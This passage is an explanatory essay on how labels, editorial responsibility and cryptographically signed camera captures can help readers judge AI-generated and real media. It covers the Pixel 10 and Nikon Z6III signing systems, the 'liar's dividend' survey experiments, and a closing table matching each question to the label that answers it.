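An editor who publishes a story is responsible for its facts whether a reporter, a translator or an AI tool wrote the sentences, even without a full record of how it was made. This is the reasoning behind the EU's exemption for reviewed text. The arrangement works because mistakes and deception have consequences. Anyone can darken the smoke from an explosion or combine pictures from different moments without AI, and *Unspectacular Feed* notes that photojournalists have lost jobs, or had their archives withdrawn, for such edits.

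A known publisher can also disown a fake. In July 2024, a deepfake of President Biden cursing his opponents spread with a PBS NewsHour logo on it. Leibowicz writes that PBS, the American public broadcaster, said through its official channels that it did not condone such alterations.

The same case shows that a name is easy to steal, since the fake used the broadcaster's logo. Many social media accounts have no known person behind them, and a new publisher has no reputation to lose. Responsibility also helps mostly after publication, by giving a harmed person someone to complain to.

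### Cameras that sign what they record

In a post quoted in Engadget's *Instagram chief*, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argues for having camera makers mark real pictures instead of relying on platforms to recognise AI ones. He expects platforms to get worse at identifying AI content as it becomes more realistic.

Google's Pixel 10 phones already sign the photographs they take, using Content Credentials. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain that Google wants to replace the division between "AI" and "not AI" with one between media that has verifiable proof of how it was made and media that doesn't. Their account of the process comes down to four steps:

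1. A security chip in the phone creates a private key, which stays in the chip, and a matching public key.
2. Google's servers check that the request comes from a genuine phone running the genuine camera app, and issue a certificate for the public key.
3. When someone takes a picture, the phone signs the file and adds the time from a clock that the user can't change.
4. Software such as Google Photos checks the signature and displays the record.

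According to Google, the notice for an ordinary Pixel 10 photograph includes "Media captured with a camera" and the name of the company that signed the information. If someone later edits the photograph in Google Photos, the app adds the edit to the record.

A valid signature proves that a particular kind of device recorded the file at about the stated time, and that nobody has changed the file since without leaving a trace. It doesn't prove that the scene was genuine. Actors can stage an injury in front of a signing camera, and someone can use the same camera to photograph a printed AI picture.

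The signature also doesn't cover a caption that someone adds later. The real crowd photograph with the false caption would pass the check, and a notice that a camera took it might make the caption more convincing. The recorded time could still help a fact-checker if the crowd gathered on a different day from the protest.

The proof also depends on the camera's security. Nikon added signing to its Z6III camera in August 2025, using a certificate that users request online and load into the camera. Within weeks, a contributor to the website Nikon Rumors showed that the camera could sign images fraudulently. According to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, Nikon paused the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

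PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that online checking tools still accepted images from cameras whose certificates Nikon had revoked. Photographers who already had a certificate could also keep signing new pictures if they didn't connect the camera to Nikon's cloud service. Someone who relies on a "captured with a camera" notice is therefore trusting both the camera maker and whoever wrote the checking software.

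### When real evidence looks fake

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can claim that AI made it. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend." AI labels don't address this problem, but signed photographs could help with it.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022 to test whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as fake. Participants learned about a real politician's scandal from a written report or a video. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation or a deepfake. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

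In response to written reports, the two versions of the false claim raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with no response. That would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of support to about the 57th or 58th. Even people from the opposing party became more supportive. In the last experiment, 44% of those who saw no response believed the politician had made the offensive remark, compared with 36% and 35% of those who read the false claims. Earlier experiments, which measured belief less clearly, found no significant change in it.

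The lie mostly failed against video. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain in support.

It's less clear that the dividend comes from people's awareness of fakes. Claiming misinformation worked better than apologising, but not significantly better than a plain denial. Politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes, and Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that the dividend may be no larger today than it was then.

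The reassuring result for video may also be out of date, because these experiments took place before AI could produce the realistic video that is now common. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) offers more recent evidence from Sudan. It examines how people on X responded when the Sudanese politician Ardol claimed that opponents had used AI and samples of his voice to fake a recording. Most rejected the claim. Many thought AI at the time couldn't produce the insider jokes and local jargon, and a few told Ardol that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake. The argument about jokes and jargon gets weaker as AI improves. People who reply to a politician's post are also not a random sample of the public.

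A signature would give a journalist better evidence against the claim that AI made a recording than the quality of the jokes does, but it wouldn't help against the claim that actors staged the scene. None of these experiments tested whether a signature would change anyone's mind, and a politician's supporters might distrust the company that issued it. A mistaken AI label on real footage would support the lie that AI made it.

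### Witnesses without a signing camera

A liar could also point out that a recording has no signature. That should count for more when more real pictures are signed. Suppose a feed has 900 real photographs and 100 AI pictures, and only the real ones can be signed. If 5% of the photographs are signed, 855 are not, so about 10% of the unsigned pictures are AI-made, roughly the same share as in the whole feed. If 90% of the photographs are signed, only 90 are not, so 53% of the unsigned pictures are AI-made.

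Readers would then have good reason to doubt an unsigned picture, and someone who filmed a police beating on a phone too old to sign the video would be less likely to be believed. The fact-checking experiment with "TRUE" stamps hints at the same effect, since people became less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp.

Some people can't get a signature. Nikon requires photographers to register with its cloud service and warns that signing may not be available in some countries. Even a signed picture can lose its proof if a platform removes the record when the picture is uploaded.

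Other people can sign their pictures but have to stay anonymous. If a phone used the same key for every picture, someone could link a photograph a protester posted anonymously to one the protester posted under their real name. Lynch and Hanna explain that the Pixel avoids this by using each key for only one image. Google's servers check the phone and the app without asking for a user account, and Google's policy is not to log internet addresses that could identify the user. The protester still has to trust Google to follow that policy, and the picture itself may reveal who they are, for instance by showing the view from their window.

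Anonymity protects the witness, but readers can't use an anonymous signature to find someone who can answer questions about the scene. A newsroom can help by confirming privately who took the picture and publishing it under the newsroom's name. The witness stays anonymous to the public, the signature shows that a phone recorded the file, and the editor is responsible for the caption.

### Which label answers which question

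| What someone wants to know | What answers it | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI make or change this? | Process label | Whoever applied it being right; a missing label shows little |
| Which part did AI make, and why? | Detailed label | The maker's honesty and care |
| Did a person check it? | Detailed label, ideally naming the checker | The publisher's word, which readers can rarely test |
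| Who answers for it? | Named editor or publisher | The name being genuine and the person reachable |
| Did a camera record this? | Signed capture notice | The camera's security, and platforms keeping the record |
| Was the scene staged? | No label; other footage or witnesses | Someone investigating |
| Is the caption true? | Fact-check, or a note with an explanation | Someone checking the claim in time |
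| Could this mislead me? | Harm label or hybrid label | A judgment about what viewers will believe |
| Did the maker mean to mislead? | No label; messages, payments or an account's history | Access to evidence outside the item |
| Does this code work? | No label; a test the reviewer can run | The test covering what matters |
| Whom is this agent acting for? | Agent identifier linked to its user | The website being allowed to see that link |
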